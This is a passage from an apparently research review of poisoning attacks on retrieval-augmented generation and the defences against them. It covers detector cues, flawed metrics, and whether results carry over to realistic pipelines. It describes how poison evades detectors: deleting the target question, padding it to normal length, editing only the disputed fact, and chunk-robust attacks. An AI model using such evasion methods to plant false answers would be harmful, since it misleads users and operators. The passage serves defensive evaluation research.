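| Financial | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Legal | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Containment is 1.00 on Natural Questions because PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question in front of every passage. But the released archive contains only the false stories, so a team that downloads the passages without running the code gets a containment of zero. Two teams could therefore both report testing against PoisonedRAG after using different text.

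The length-overlap figure for the legal data reflects the clean passages more than the attack. Kumar and Sahaym cut the contracts into passages of exactly 150 words, so a passage of any other length stands out.

Length overlap is also a coarse measure. On Natural Questions, ℓ₅ is 8 words and ℓ₉₅ is 195, so PoisonedRAG's passages of about 36 words count as overlapping. But they are much shorter than the typical clean passage, and a detector that uses only length identifies them with an AUROC of 0.806.

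### What a cue is worth by itself

Kumar and Sahaym built two deliberately crude detectors. One looks for the target question in the passage, and the other looks only at the passage's length. On Natural Questions, the question-matching detector missed no poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 2.5% of clean ones, while RAGuard missed 19% of poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 6.5% of clean ones. On the medical collection, both crude detectors caught every poisoned passage and wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of clean ones.

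A near-perfect result on such poison is therefore weak evidence that a defence can detect anything beyond the cue. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a check that removes passages closely matching the question. With that check, PoisonedRAG and two other existing attacks each had an attack success rate (ASR) below 12% on all three benchmarks and all three models tested. The team had a reason to show that older attacks were easy to catch, because the paper also introduces an attack that leaves the question out, but the two teams' results agree.

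An attacker who knows about the check can simply delete the question, and the important issue is how much that costs in retrieval.

### An audit of 21 evaluations

Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences to find out what kind of poison each had used.

| Poison used in the evaluation | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the target question | 8 | TrustRAG, RAGDefender, TriShieldRAG, RSB |
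| No question, but a length or repetition cue | 5 | RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, RADAR, the attention filter |
| No question, written in another way | 2 | GMTP |
| Could not be determined | 6 | RAGuard, FilterRAG, PRA-RAG |

For three of the eight, the released code adds the question to the passages, and for another four the paper says the passages contain it. The eighth is RAGOrigin, a method for tracing a false answer to the passages responsible. Kumar and Sahaym searched its released data and found the target question in all 500 poisoned passages and in none of the 9,500 clean ones.

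Readers cannot always tell from a paper what a team tested. According to the audit, Zhou and colleagues describe passages without the question as the default in their TrustRAG tests, but their released attack code has no option to leave the question out.

Four of the five evaluations with a different cue used poison that repeated the same text two to ten times. The fifth tested D-SCAN, which looks for changes in the generator's attention. In that test, the clean passages all had 100 words, while the poisoned ones had 119 to 162. Counting words alone would have given an AUROC of 0.999.

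Between 8 and 14 of the 21 evaluations used poison containing the question, with six cases undetermined. At least 13 used poison with either that cue or one based on length or repetition. But a cue in the poison doesn't show that the defence relied on it. RobustRAG, for example, doesn't try to detect poison, so repetition can't have helped it by making poison easier to detect.

The audit also found that 12 of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the operating point. These apparently include RobustRAG, which has no such rate. Even excluding it, readers of about half the evaluations cannot tell how much clean text the defence removed to get its result. Only one evaluation reported a ranking measure such as the AUROC.

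### Deleting the question

The best-controlled experiment in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* tests PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions passages with and without the target question in front, keeping everything else the same. It covers 40 questions with ten candidate passages each, from a collection of 24,295 documents. The retriever returned 99% of the poisoned passages when they began with the question and 93% when they didn't.

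Kumar and Sahaym built one of the detectors in the table, a small neural network that estimates the probability that a passage is poisoned. Its inputs include the passage's length, its overlap with the question and its embedding.

| Detector | Misses with the question | Misses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question matching only | 0% | 88% |
| RAGuard | 19% | 76% |
| RAGDefender | 5% | 17% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's network | 2% | 12% |
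| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7% |

RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758 when the poison did not include the question, and its miss rate rose from 0.191 to 0.763. A question followed by a story could trigger two of RAGuard's checks, because the passage is very similar to the question and its two halves may differ in perplexity. Changing the threshold would not have prevented the decline. At a fixed 5% false-positive rate, RAGuard missed 22% of the poison with the question and 80% without it.

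The network held up better, but deleting the question also shortened the poisoned passages from a median of 36 words to 28. That may have made length a stronger cue and hidden some of the harm to detection.

TrustRAG and RAGDefender depend less on the question because they look for groups of similar passages. The similarity among PoisonedRAG's five passages also comes from how they were written, and most of it remains after the question is deleted.

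The question still affects these defences indirectly, through retrieval. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code for TrustRAG and RAGDefender on the top five passages, after ranking the poison against clean passages that PoisonedRAG had retrieved. An average of 4.79 of the five passages were poisoned when the poison included the question, but only 2.40 when it didn't, so each filter had a smaller group to find. Without the question, TrustRAG removed 85% of the retrieved poison, down from 99%, and RAGDefender removed 60%, down from 71%.

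Deleting the question therefore helped the attacker against TrustRAG, which left 0.36 poisoned passages per question instead of 0.05. It hurt the attacker against RAGDefender, which left 0.97 instead of 1.37, because the drop in the number of poisoned passages retrieved outweighed the filter's lower detection rate.

An average of 2.40 out of five is 48%, the same share of the top five that Zou and colleagues reported for their false stories alone. The 93% retrieval figure comes from an easier setting, with a much smaller collection and ten places instead of five. So an attacker who leaves out the question may lose about half the places in a realistic collection, although the stories alone still fooled the system on most questions.

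### Padding the poison to a normal length

In the medical collection, the poisoned passages were much shorter than the clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym padded them to match the clean passages in length, leaving the false claim and the target question in place. They used three kinds of filler because genuine sentences might change a detector's score for reasons other than length. The last three columns of the table refer to their own network.

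| Filler | TrustRAG's first stage misses | Network misses at its own threshold | Network misses at 5% false positives | Network's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| Genuine sentences | 78.1% | 98.5% | 57.0% | 0.880 |
| The same sentences with the words shuffled | 82.7% | 98.6% | 32.1% | 0.953 |
| Made-up words | 84.3% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.999 |

The retriever still returned between 84% and 97% of the padded passages. With shuffled filler, 94% of the planted passages were retrieved and also got past the network, compared with none before the padding.

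TrustRAG doesn't measure length, so the padding probably defeated it in another way. Filler makes the five passages less alike, and TrustRAG keeps any cluster below its similarity threshold. If that is why the padding worked, the result shows that TrustRAG's clustering is fragile, but not that it relied on length.

RAGDefender, by contrast, missed 41% of the poison padded with genuine sentences and also removed 60% of the clean passages, up from 6%. When the poison contained made-up words instead, it missed less than 1% of the poison and removed 7% of the clean passages.

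The important cue differs between collections. Deleting the question raised the network's miss rate by less than one percentage point on medical text but by 42 points on financial text. Padding raised it by 98 points on medical text but by only one point on financial text, where the poison was already of normal length. A team that made only one of these changes could easily conclude that its detector didn't depend on cues.

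Removing both cues from the medical poison made the network miss all of it, but the retriever now returned only 18% of the planted passages, so most of them could not affect an answer. Kumar and Sahaym also tested length-matched poison made by changing only the disputed fact in genuine passages. On Natural Questions, the network missed 95% of this poison and the retriever returned 86% of it. On medical text, the network missed all of it and the retriever returned 96%.

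### A good ranking with a useless threshold

With shuffled filler, the network has an AUROC of 0.953 but misses 98.6% of the poison at its own threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when most of the poison falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

The counts and score ranges in this example are invented, but they reproduce the published figures. Suppose the network scores 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean passages and flags any passage with an estimated probability of at least 0.5.

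| Score | Poisoned passages | Clean passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 14 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 665 | 50 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 311 | 60 |
| Below 0.01 | 10 | 890 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the network catches 14 poisoned passages and misses 986. At 0.1, it catches 679 and misses 321 (32.1%), but wrongly flags 50 clean passages (5%).

Each poisoned passage outscores all the clean ones in lower rows and, on average, half of those in its own row, which gives

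AUROC = (14 × 1,000 + 665 × 975 + 311 × 920 + 10 × 445) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.953

Most poisoned passages still score higher than most clean ones, but nearly all of both groups are now below 0.5.

RAGuard also had an AUROC of 0.953 on the original Natural Questions passages, but it missed 19% of them at its own threshold. The two AUROCs alone don't show that one detector caught most of the poison and the other almost none.

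The network's threshold failed largely because the network had learned that poisoned passages are short. When Kumar and Sahaym removed length from its inputs, the miss rate with shuffled filler fell from 98.8% to 2.6%, and the AUROC rose from 0.962 to 0.999. These figures come from a separate set of runs, so the starting values differ slightly. A model based on decision trees caught all the padded poison using the same inputs as the original network, so a detector that uses passage length does not have to fail this way.

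An operator can partly fix this kind of failure by setting the threshold from a sample of clean text, as with a perplexity filter. When Kumar and Sahaym tried this on the poison padded with genuine sentences, the miss rate fell from 98% to 75% and the false-positive rate rose by 1.5 percentage points.

No threshold can help when a detector fails to rank poison as more suspicious than clean text. With both cues removed from the medical poison, the network's AUROC was 0.503, which is about chance. RAGuard's result without the question is closer to this failure, because RAGuard missed most of the poison even at a matched false-positive rate.

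A badly chosen threshold can also go unnoticed when the poison has a strong cue. On the unmodified medical passages, the network scored nearly everything close to 0 or 1, so any threshold in between would have given the same result. Kumar and Sahaym compared three rules for setting the threshold in 26 tests. In 12 tests, all three rules gave the same result for every passage, although in two of those 12, two of the rules were identical by design. Kumar and Sahaym recommend comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate and publishing containment and length overlap with the results.

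### How reliable the evidence is

No other team has replicated these experiments. A conference rejected an earlier version of the paper, and Kumar and Sahaym withdrew all its numerical results after checking their code. A later draft also contained an error in their implementation of DRS, a detector that looks for unusual embeddings. The error made DRS appear to flag 94.5% of clean medical passages, but the corrected figure is 3.5%. Kumar and Sahaym disclose these problems, which makes the paper easier to check, but they may not have found every error.

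One of the remaining tables seems to be mislabelled. It lists a set of Natural Questions passages as lacking the target question, but the retriever returned 99% of them and RAGuard missed only 16%. Both figures are close to the results for passages that include the question, whereas RAGuard missed 76% of passages without the question.

Seven of the published defences in the main comparison are re-implementations, and only TrustRAG and RAGDefender also ran with their released code. Deleting the question damaged RAGuard more than any other published defence, but RAGuard ran only as a re-implementation. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, by RAGuard's developers, reports a miss rate of 3.8% and a false-positive rate of 2.8% on Natural Questions, compared with 19.1% and 6.5% in the re-implementation. The developers retrieved 15 passages per question from the full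 collection and set the thresholds from 1,000 random texts, whereas Kumar and Sahaym used at most 200 clean passages that the retriever had returned.

The published description of RAGuard may be impossible to follow exactly. It says that RAGuard flags any retrieved passage that is more similar to the question than 97.5% of a random sample. But the retrieved passages are the 15 best matches from over 2.6 million, so they would almost always exceed that threshold, and the filter would remove nearly all of them. The low false-positive rate that the developers reported suggests that their code did something else, but the audit found no public code to check.

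These differences make RAGuard's absolute miss rates uncertain. The comparison with and without the question is more reliable because the same implementation produced both results. Chance is also unlikely to explain the 57-percentage-point rise in the miss rate. Even if the poisoned passages for each question count as one observation, 40 questions give a margin of error of about 13 points on each miss rate.

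The evidence that a detector can have a high AUROC but fail at its own threshold depends heavily on the network, which is not a published defence. TrustRAG produces no score to rank, so it has no AUROC to compare with its failure under padding. An ordinary perplexity filter showed a milder form of this problem on medical poison padded with genuine sentences. Its AUROC was 0.981, but it missed 36% of the poison at its own threshold, compared with 9% at a matched 5% false-positive rate.

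Containment and length overlap are poor predictors of how a particular defence will respond. Kumar and Sahaym checked 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence, and the predicted direction was wrong for 40 of them, compared with about 45 expected from guessing. They claim only that the measures predict which collections will produce near-perfect scores, and call this a hypothesis with four observations. All four collections had a containment of 1.00, so only length overlap could predict differences between them.

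A poison set can also be easy to detect even when neither measure shows a problem. PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions passages without the question have a containment of 0 and a length overlap of 1, yet TrustRAG's released code removed 98% of them when they were among ten candidates.

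## Does a lower attack success rate mean the system is safer?

A lower attack success rate (ASR) does not necessarily mean the system is safer. A defence can lower the ASR by refusing to answer, and it can stop some false answers while causing others. The rate also depends on how the tester decides whether an attack succeeded. In one experiment, two scoring rules were applied to the same answers, and TrustRAG made no difference to the ASR under one rule but cut it by two-thirds under the other.

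### Four answers to each question

Dahal and Xiong published that experiment in October 2026. They saved four answers to each question, using clean and poisoned retrieval, each with and without the defence. They kept the target answer, generator and decoding settings the same across all four.

Matching the answers question by question shows which ones the defence changed. A target answer is *prevented* if it appears under attack without the defence but not with it, and *introduced* if it appears under attack only with the defence. Three measures follow:

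N = P − J = r_p0 − r_p1

H = r_c1 − r_c0

Γ = N + H

P is the share of all questions for which the defence prevents the target answer, and J is the share for which it introduces the target answer. Each r is the share of answers that give the target. The label p means poisoned retrieval, c means clean retrieval, 0 means no defence and 1 means the defence is used. N is the net reduction in the ASR, and H is the change in r on clean retrieval when the defence is added. Their sum, Γ, measures how far the defence narrows the gap in r between poisoned and clean retrieval.

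The main tests used PoisonedRAG passages and 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. For each question, the system retrieved five passages and Llama-3-8B generated the answer. The table shows how many HotpotQA responses contained the target answer when the attacker planted one passage per question.

| Retrieval | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 60 |

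Under attack, TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers and introduced 20, so N is 0. On clean retrieval, the number of target answers rose from 17 to 29, so H and the sum are both 12 percentage points. The attack now adds 31 target answers (60 − 29) instead of 43 (60 − 17), but only because more answers contained the target when there was no attack. A reader who saw only the sum could mistake this for an improvement.

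The sum is also a poor way to rank defences. The next table adds a simple instruction telling the generator to be cautious about unreliable evidence, and KeywordAgg, which Dahal and Xiong adapted from the keyword version of RobustRAG.

| Defence | Prevented | Introduced | N | H | N + H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 20 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| KeywordAgg | 15 | 15 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 7 | 19 | −12 | −13 | −25 |

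KeywordAgg did as well as TrustRAG under attack and better on clean retrieval, but its sum is 22 points lower. Dahal and Xiong recommend reading the sum only alongside N, H and the ASR. The sum adds no information to N and H, so an operator can ignore it.

Comparing the ASR before and after would have been enough to show that TrustRAG had no net effect here. A tester who follows only the attacks that worked before, as *InceptionRAG* does with its bypass rate, misses the introduced answers. TrustRAG's bypass rate in this test would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, which suggests that it stopped a third of the attacks.

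It is partly a coincidence that TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers and introduced exactly 20 others. The 95% interval for N runs from −12 to 13 points. When the team changed how the retriever encoded passages, TrustRAG prevented 21 target answers in both variants but introduced only 10 in one and 12 in the other. On Natural Questions, it reduced the number of target answers from 64 to 46. With five poisoned passages per HotpotQA question, it prevented 65 target answers and introduced one.

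Other tests also contain introduced answers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, two attacks never succeeded against the undefended system but succeeded on 4% of questions under TrustRAG, so all of those successes must have been introduced. Four answers in 100 could be noise, but accuracy also fell from 97% to about 71%.

### Mentioning the target or endorsing it

All of Dahal and Xiong's counts so far come from string matching, which can penalise an answer that mentions the target only to reject it. TrustRAG's answers to ordinary questions had a median length of about 170 words, long enough to include such mentions.

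String matching on HotpotQA showed TrustRAG preventing 20 false answers and introducing 20, for a net effect of zero. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended answer named the target while questioning or rejecting the poisoned evidence. By their count, TrustRAG reduced the number of false answers by 10.

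They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the target. The judge could reply "uncertain", and the table gives the number of uncertain labels in brackets. All the figures are for one poisoned passage per question.

| Benchmark and scoring | No defence | TrustRAG | KeywordAgg | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, string | 60 | 60 | 60 | 72 |
| HotpotQA, judge | 35 (9) | 11 (10) | 34 (13) | 61 (10) |
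| Natural Questions, string | 64 | 46 | 42 | 70 |
| Natural Questions, judge | 42 (11) | 7 (11) | 20 (13) | 55 (13) |

Under string matching, TrustRAG looks useless on HotpotQA and slightly worse than KeywordAgg on Natural Questions. By the judge's labels, it is the best defence on both. It would still be the best if every uncertain TrustRAG answer endorsed the target and no uncertain answer from the other systems did. TrustRAG would then have 21 endorsing answers on HotpotQA, against 35 for the undefended system, and 18 on Natural Questions, against 20 for KeywordAgg.

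The judge found 24 fewer endorsements with TrustRAG on HotpotQA, whereas the human review found a net reduction of 10. The review covered only questions where the string-matching result differed between the undefended and defended answers. In another 40 questions, both answers contained the target. In many of these, the undefended answer may have endorsed the target and the defended answer rejected it, which string matching cannot detect.

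The rise from 17 to 29 on clean retrieval is also a string count, so some of it may come from longer answers that mention more names. The cautious instruction, by contrast, made the system worse under both scoring rules, which suggests that asking a model to watch for bad evidence is not a safe substitute for a tested defence.

### How far to trust the judge

Human reviewers labelled 100 answers without knowing which defence had produced them. Five of the answers had no defined target. The judge gave a definite label on whether the answer endorsed the target for 69 of the other 95, and it agreed with the reviewers on 64 of those. Agreement was therefore 67% of the 95 if uncertain labels count as disagreements. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so agreement on typical answers may be higher. However, the reviewers were Dahal and Xiong themselves, so the check was not independent.

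The judge was less reliable on whether answers were correct than on endorsement. It agreed with the reviewers on 50 of 68 definite labels for correctness, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.74 for endorsement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*ToxicRAG* (2026), which introduces an attack that plants a single passage, reports better agreement between a model judge and human labels. Three researchers labelled 300 cases by majority vote, and the judge matched them on 285. On each of three benchmarks, the ASR based on the judge's labels was within three percentage points of the ASR based on human labels.

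String matching can be adequate when there is no defence. Zou and colleagues' own reading of their system's answers suggests this, since they found few disagreements with string matching. In one, GPT-4 said that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* only in an alternate universe, and string matching counted the attack as successful. The generator received almost only poisoned text, so it was less likely to discuss rival answers. Dahal and Xiong's results fit this explanation. Without a defence, string matching on HotpotQA counted 25 more successful attacks than the judge did with one poisoned passage, and 19 more with five.

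Like string matching, a model judge can't distinguish endorsing the target answer from mentioning it if it only checks whether the target appears. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that its defence beat the baseline under both a string rule and a model judge. But the judge also counted any answer that included the target as a successful attack, so the agreement between the two measures is little evidence about endorsement. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) likewise used a judge that checked only whether the response contained the target. This does fix a cruder error, in which string matching finds the target "no" inside "I do not know" and counts an abstention as a successful attack.

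Research on jailbreaks shows how much the choice of judge can matter. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared three general-purpose models with human labels on 596 responses. The judges were usually right when they reported a success (precision of 0.81 to 0.94), but they found only between 6% and 65% of the real successes, a measure called recall. The reported rate follows from

reported ASR = true ASR × recall / precision

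If the true ASR is 50% and the judge's precision is 0.9, the measured ASR is 36% with a recall of 0.65 but 3% with a recall of 0.06. In the same study, adding a refusal sentence before harmful text often changed the verdict. A similar weakness in a RAG judge could make defences such as TrustRAG look more effective than they are, because their answers may include warnings even when they endorse the false claim. Dahal and Xiong's human review makes it unlikely that such judge errors explain the whole improvement.

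### Successful attacks that string matching misses

Some testers count an attack as successful only if the response contains the target answer and omits the correct one. This avoids penalising a system that mentions a false claim to reject it, but it also misses some successful attacks. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes a case in which the target answer included the correct answer, "midpiece", so the attack could never be counted as successful under this rule.

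*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) gives a more worrying example, from a system that answers questions about UK building rules. The attack planted three invented notices, each claiming that a 2026 amendment had changed a required measurement. All 18 answers presented the false measurement as current. None counted as a successful attack, because they also gave the real measurement as the older rule, and 10 were scored as fully correct. One false measurement was harmless, since it widened an escape stair from the required 800 mm to 900 mm, but another lowered the guarding at the edge of a roof from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm.

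Jiao and colleagues score GuardRAG by using string matching to check separately for the target and the correct answer, so an answer that names both can count as both a successful attack and a correct answer. A tester can avoid this by giving each answer one of four labels: correct, endorses the target, wrong in another way, or declines to answer. The shares then add up to 100%, so a fall in one means a rise in at least one other. Answers that present both claims as equally likely would need a fifth label.

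### One poisoned passage or five

A defence's effect on the ASR can also depend on how many passages the attacker plants. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that look for unusual contrasts among the five retrieval scores. One measures the gap between scores and the other their spread. If a detector flags a set of passages, the system declines to answer. Dahal and Xiong set the detectors' thresholds using 500 clean questions, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate.

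| Benchmark | Poisoned passages | Target answers without a defence | Stopped by the gap detector | Stopped by the spread detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 64 | 32 | 36 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 92 | 1 | 1 |

Both detectors need genuine passages to compare with the poisoned ones. When the attacker planted five passages per HotpotQA question, every set of five retrieved passages was entirely poisoned, so the detectors had no genuine passages for comparison.

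Even at a looser threshold, with a false-positive rate of 20%, none of the six detectors the team tried stopped more than 4 of the 96 target answers. The AUROC of the gap and spread detectors fell from 0.999 with one poisoned passage to 0.46 with five, slightly worse than chance. The same drop occurred when the team used Mistral-7B as the generator, encoded all passages with the same length limit, or used cosine similarity.

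TrustRAG has the opposite pattern. It did best against five similar passages, which it could find as a group. Testing only one budget could therefore make either defence look much better than the other. An attacker who knew which defence the operator used could choose the budget that suited the attack.

### What limits the experiment

Dahal and Xiong used only 100 questions per benchmark, and these aren't fully independent because groups of ten share planted passages. Their intervals allow for this, but they are based on only ten groups per benchmark.

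The defences are adaptations that share one interface, and they may perform differently from the original systems. Because of an early error, the interface saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final answers and discarded text that contained the target. On HotpotQA, this lowered the count of successful attacks from 60 to 23 with one poisoned passage and from 91 to 26 with five. Without the correction, KeywordAgg would have seemed to stop most attacks.

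The generators are also old. Llama-3-8B dates from 2024. The checks on Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B did not repeat the full comparison of defences. Newer models may mention and reject false claims more often, which would make string matching even less reliable, but the experiment did not test this.

TrustRAG's low endorsement count also doesn't show whether its answers remain useful. On 200 separate clean questions from each benchmark, the judge could not decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct for 147 from HotpotQA and 139 from Natural Questions. A vague answer endorses nothing, so vagueness could explain part of the low count.

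### Refusing to answer

A system that refuses every question has an ASR of zero against any attack that plants false answers. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and aim to minimise the ASR while keeping accuracy above a chosen minimum. Their minimum applies to accuracy under attack, so an operator would need a second minimum for accuracy on ordinary questions. Many studies provide neither minimum, and Liu and colleagues found that only 58 of the 118 defence studies they reviewed measured how well the system still did its task.

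*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails for chat models, found that the set-up with the best safety score on Gemini models also refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests.

The building-rules experiment by He is the clearest RAG example. It used LightRAG, which retrieves both text passages and a graph of linked facts, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the generator. One defence is a provenance filter that blocks passages from documents that aren't on an approved list. Another checks each sentence of the answer against its cited source and withholds the answer if it can't confirm the sentence. The table covers 72 attacked questions, with three runs each, and 78 questions without an attack.

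| Defence | ASR | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Provenance filter | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Citation check | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Both | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |

The combination had the lowest ASR, but it answered fewer attacked questions correctly than the undefended system and failed on most of the ordinary questions as well. A paper could hide this by reporting accuracy only for the questions the system answered. On that measure, the combination scored 84%, almost the same as the filter alone.

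The citation check withheld answers only because it could not confirm them. It never found that a source contradicted an answer, so its low ASR is not evidence that it detected poison. The filter did not detect poison either, since it removed everything from unapproved documents, true or false. All the clean documents in this comparison were on the approved list, so the figures don't show how much harm the filter would do when a genuine document is missing from the list.

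The ASR can also leave out much of the damage. In the undefended row, only 16% of the answers met the definition of a successful attack, but 58% were not fully correct.

An attacker may also want the system to refuse. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) studies planted passages that make a model refuse on safety grounds. On Natural Questions, the attacked system replied "I don't know" in 65 of the cases examined. When the researchers removed the instruction to use that phrase, 64 of the 65 replies became explicit refusals, so the model had not simply lacked the information.

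A defence that abstains easily may produce the result such an attacker wants. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a jamming attack succeeded on 2% of questions without a defence and 13% with RobustRAG.

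## Do test results carry over to full pipelines and deployed systems?

Test results often don't carry over. Two studies from 2026 found that older poisoning attacks lose much of their effect in systems that cut documents into pieces before indexing them. But both teams also designed attacks for such systems, and these succeeded on about nine questions in ten. The researchers built these systems themselves, so the results are weak evidence of whether an attack would work against a particular product or get past its filters.

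### What common tests leave out

A standard test puts short poisoned passages straight into the collection and then asks the exact question the attacker had in mind. A real attacker has more obstacles to clear. For a single planted passage, the chance of success is

P(false answer) = P(indexed) × P(retrieved | indexed) × P(kept after reranking | retrieved) × P(false answer | kept)

If these probabilities were 50%, 80%, 60% and 90%, the attack would succeed about 22% of the time, but a test that gave the passage directly to the generator would measure a 90% success rate.

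*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how attacks on product recommendations fare in the steps after indexing. These attacks add text to a product's description to make the system recommend it. They are related to retrieval poisoning but don't plant false answers. When the edited product had originally ranked tenth, the retriever still returned it in the top ten about 80% of the time. The figure was 59% for an attack that tells the model to ignore its task, probably because the added text made the description a worse match for the shopper's query. Three attacks based on gradient searches succeeded less than 2% of the time in the full pipeline.

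The table lists common omissions and how each is likely to bias the measured attack success rate (ASR).

| What the test leaves out | Likely bias in the ASR | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking (cutting documents into pieces) | Too high for older attacks | A cut can separate the false claim from the words that get it retrieved |
| Long documents | Too high | Genuine text around the poison dilutes its match with the question |
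| Reranking | Either way | A reranker can drop the poison or move it up |
| Question rewriting | Usually too high | The attacker wrote the passage for a different wording |
| Changes to the collection | Usually too high | New genuine passages can displace the poison |
| Source controls | Too high | The operator may reject or rank down unknown sources |
| Difficulty of getting indexed | Too high | The tester skips this step |

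Tests with short passages may overstate how well some filters work, because the genuine text in a long document can hide the poisoned text. A defence can also become less effective as the collection changes, because the operator may have set its threshold on older text.

The row on indexing is based on reasoning rather than measurement. The closest evidence on changes to the collection is RSB's test, in which adding correct passages sharply reduced both PoisonedRAG's share of the top five and its ASR. For source controls, the closest evidence is He's building-rules test, in which a provenance filter also lowered the ASR. Xu and colleagues list D-RAG, a defence that applies provenance controls to the collection.

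Some tests avoid part of the problem. For example, Mohanty and colleagues made their adapted passages compete for retrieval against the full Natural Questions collection.

### Cutting documents into chunks

Suppose an attacker hides a poisoned text of L tokens at a random place in a long document, and the system cuts the document into chunks of C tokens that don't overlap. If the text is no longer than a chunk, the chance that a cut falls inside it is

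P(split) = (L − 1) / C

PoisonedRAG's passages have a median of 36 words, or about 45 tokens, so 128-token chunks would split about a third of them. AuthChain, the one-passage attack by Chang and colleagues, uses texts of about 115 words, which are longer than a chunk and would always be split. Even an intact text shares its chunk with other material, which can make the chunk's embedding less similar to the question's.

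In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four attacks in a simple pipeline and in one with chunking and reranking. They used three retrievers (Contriever, ANCE and DPR), two rerankers (MonoT5 and BGE-Reranker-Base) and chunks of 128, 256 and 512 characters. The table shows their main results, averaged over six generators and three benchmarks. CRCP is their own attack.

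| Attack | ASR with retriever and generator only | ASR with chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 88% | 15% |
| RAG Paradox | 91% | 17% |
| Joint-GCG | 92% | 32% |
| CRCP | 92% | 92% |

PoisonedRAG may have had almost no effect in the full pipeline. The system answered 48% of questions correctly under attack, compared with 49% without it. Nie and colleagues don't report how often the clean system gave the target answer, so the poison may not account for all of the remaining 15% attack success rate. Dahal and Xiong found the target string in 17 of 100 HotpotQA answers even with clean retrieval.

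The team compared the question's similarity to a whole poisoned document with its similarity to the document's best chunk. With 128-character chunks on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's best chunk typically kept only 32% of the similarity. This is puzzling because black-box PoisonedRAG passages begin with the target question, which usually fits easily into 128 characters, so the first chunk should match the question about as well as the whole document does. The team may have used the released archive of false stories, which omits the questions. If so, the test probably understates how well the complete attack survives chunking.

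The paper's text also contradicts its tables. For example, the text gives a 19-point drop in ASR when one component of CRCP is removed, but the table shows a 49-point drop. Another team therefore needs to confirm the size of the drop for older attacks.

If the drop is real, it also reduces the benefit of a defence. A filter that stops half of the successful attacks prevents 44 false answers per 100 targeted questions when the undefended ASR is 88%, but only seven or eight when it is 15%.

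### Attacks designed for chunking

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Confundo* that older attacks became weaker when the poison was part of a longer document. Their chunks were 128 tokens (about 100 words), whereas Nie and colleagues' 128-character chunks would hold only about 20. The system passed three chunks to the generator, and the attacker planted one text per question.

Confundo, the team's own attack, had an attack success rate of 88% on questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama-3-8B as the generator. AuthChain came second with 54%. The attacker had no access to the target system and couldn't query it.

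Both teams had a reason to show older attacks failing, since each was introducing a new one. A comparison within *Confundo* avoids this problem. When Hu and colleagues trained their attack without preparing it for realistic pipelines, its ASR fell from 88% to 59%. The retrieval rate fell only from 100% to 91%, so most of the loss came after retrieval, probably because many of the damaged texts were still retrieved but had less effect on the generator's output.

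Confundo stayed effective with other retrievers and with generators it had not trained against, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which its attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 86% to 92%. It also had the highest ASR of the attacks tested at every chunk size, although larger chunks weakened it slightly.

CRCP was more sensitive to chunk size. When the system embedded each chunk separately, CRCP's ASR was roughly 80% to 86% with 128-character chunks and 88% to 94% with 512-character ones. When the system embedded the whole document before dividing it, so that each chunk's embedding reflected the surrounding text, the ASR with 128-character chunks was 70% to 77%. Changing the retriever or reranker changed the ASR by only a few percentage points.

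An operator therefore shouldn't count chunking as a defence against an attacker who expects it. A detector may still catch poison that survives chunking. Hu and colleagues tested paraphrasing and reranking as defences. They also found that their poison had an average perplexity of 13, compared with 23 for the genuine text, so a filter for high perplexity would probably miss most of it. They did not report a miss rate or test TrustRAG or RobustRAG.

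Nie and colleagues tested CRCP against TrustRAG and measured an attack success rate between 68% and 79%, far above the 5% in RSB for black-box PoisonedRAG. They attribute this to CRCP needing only one highly ranked passage.

### Why studies disagree about reranking

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* found that reranking greatly weakened earlier attacks, and Nie and colleagues' results seem consistent with this. But their main comparison added chunking and reranking together, so it doesn't show how much each one weakened the attacks.

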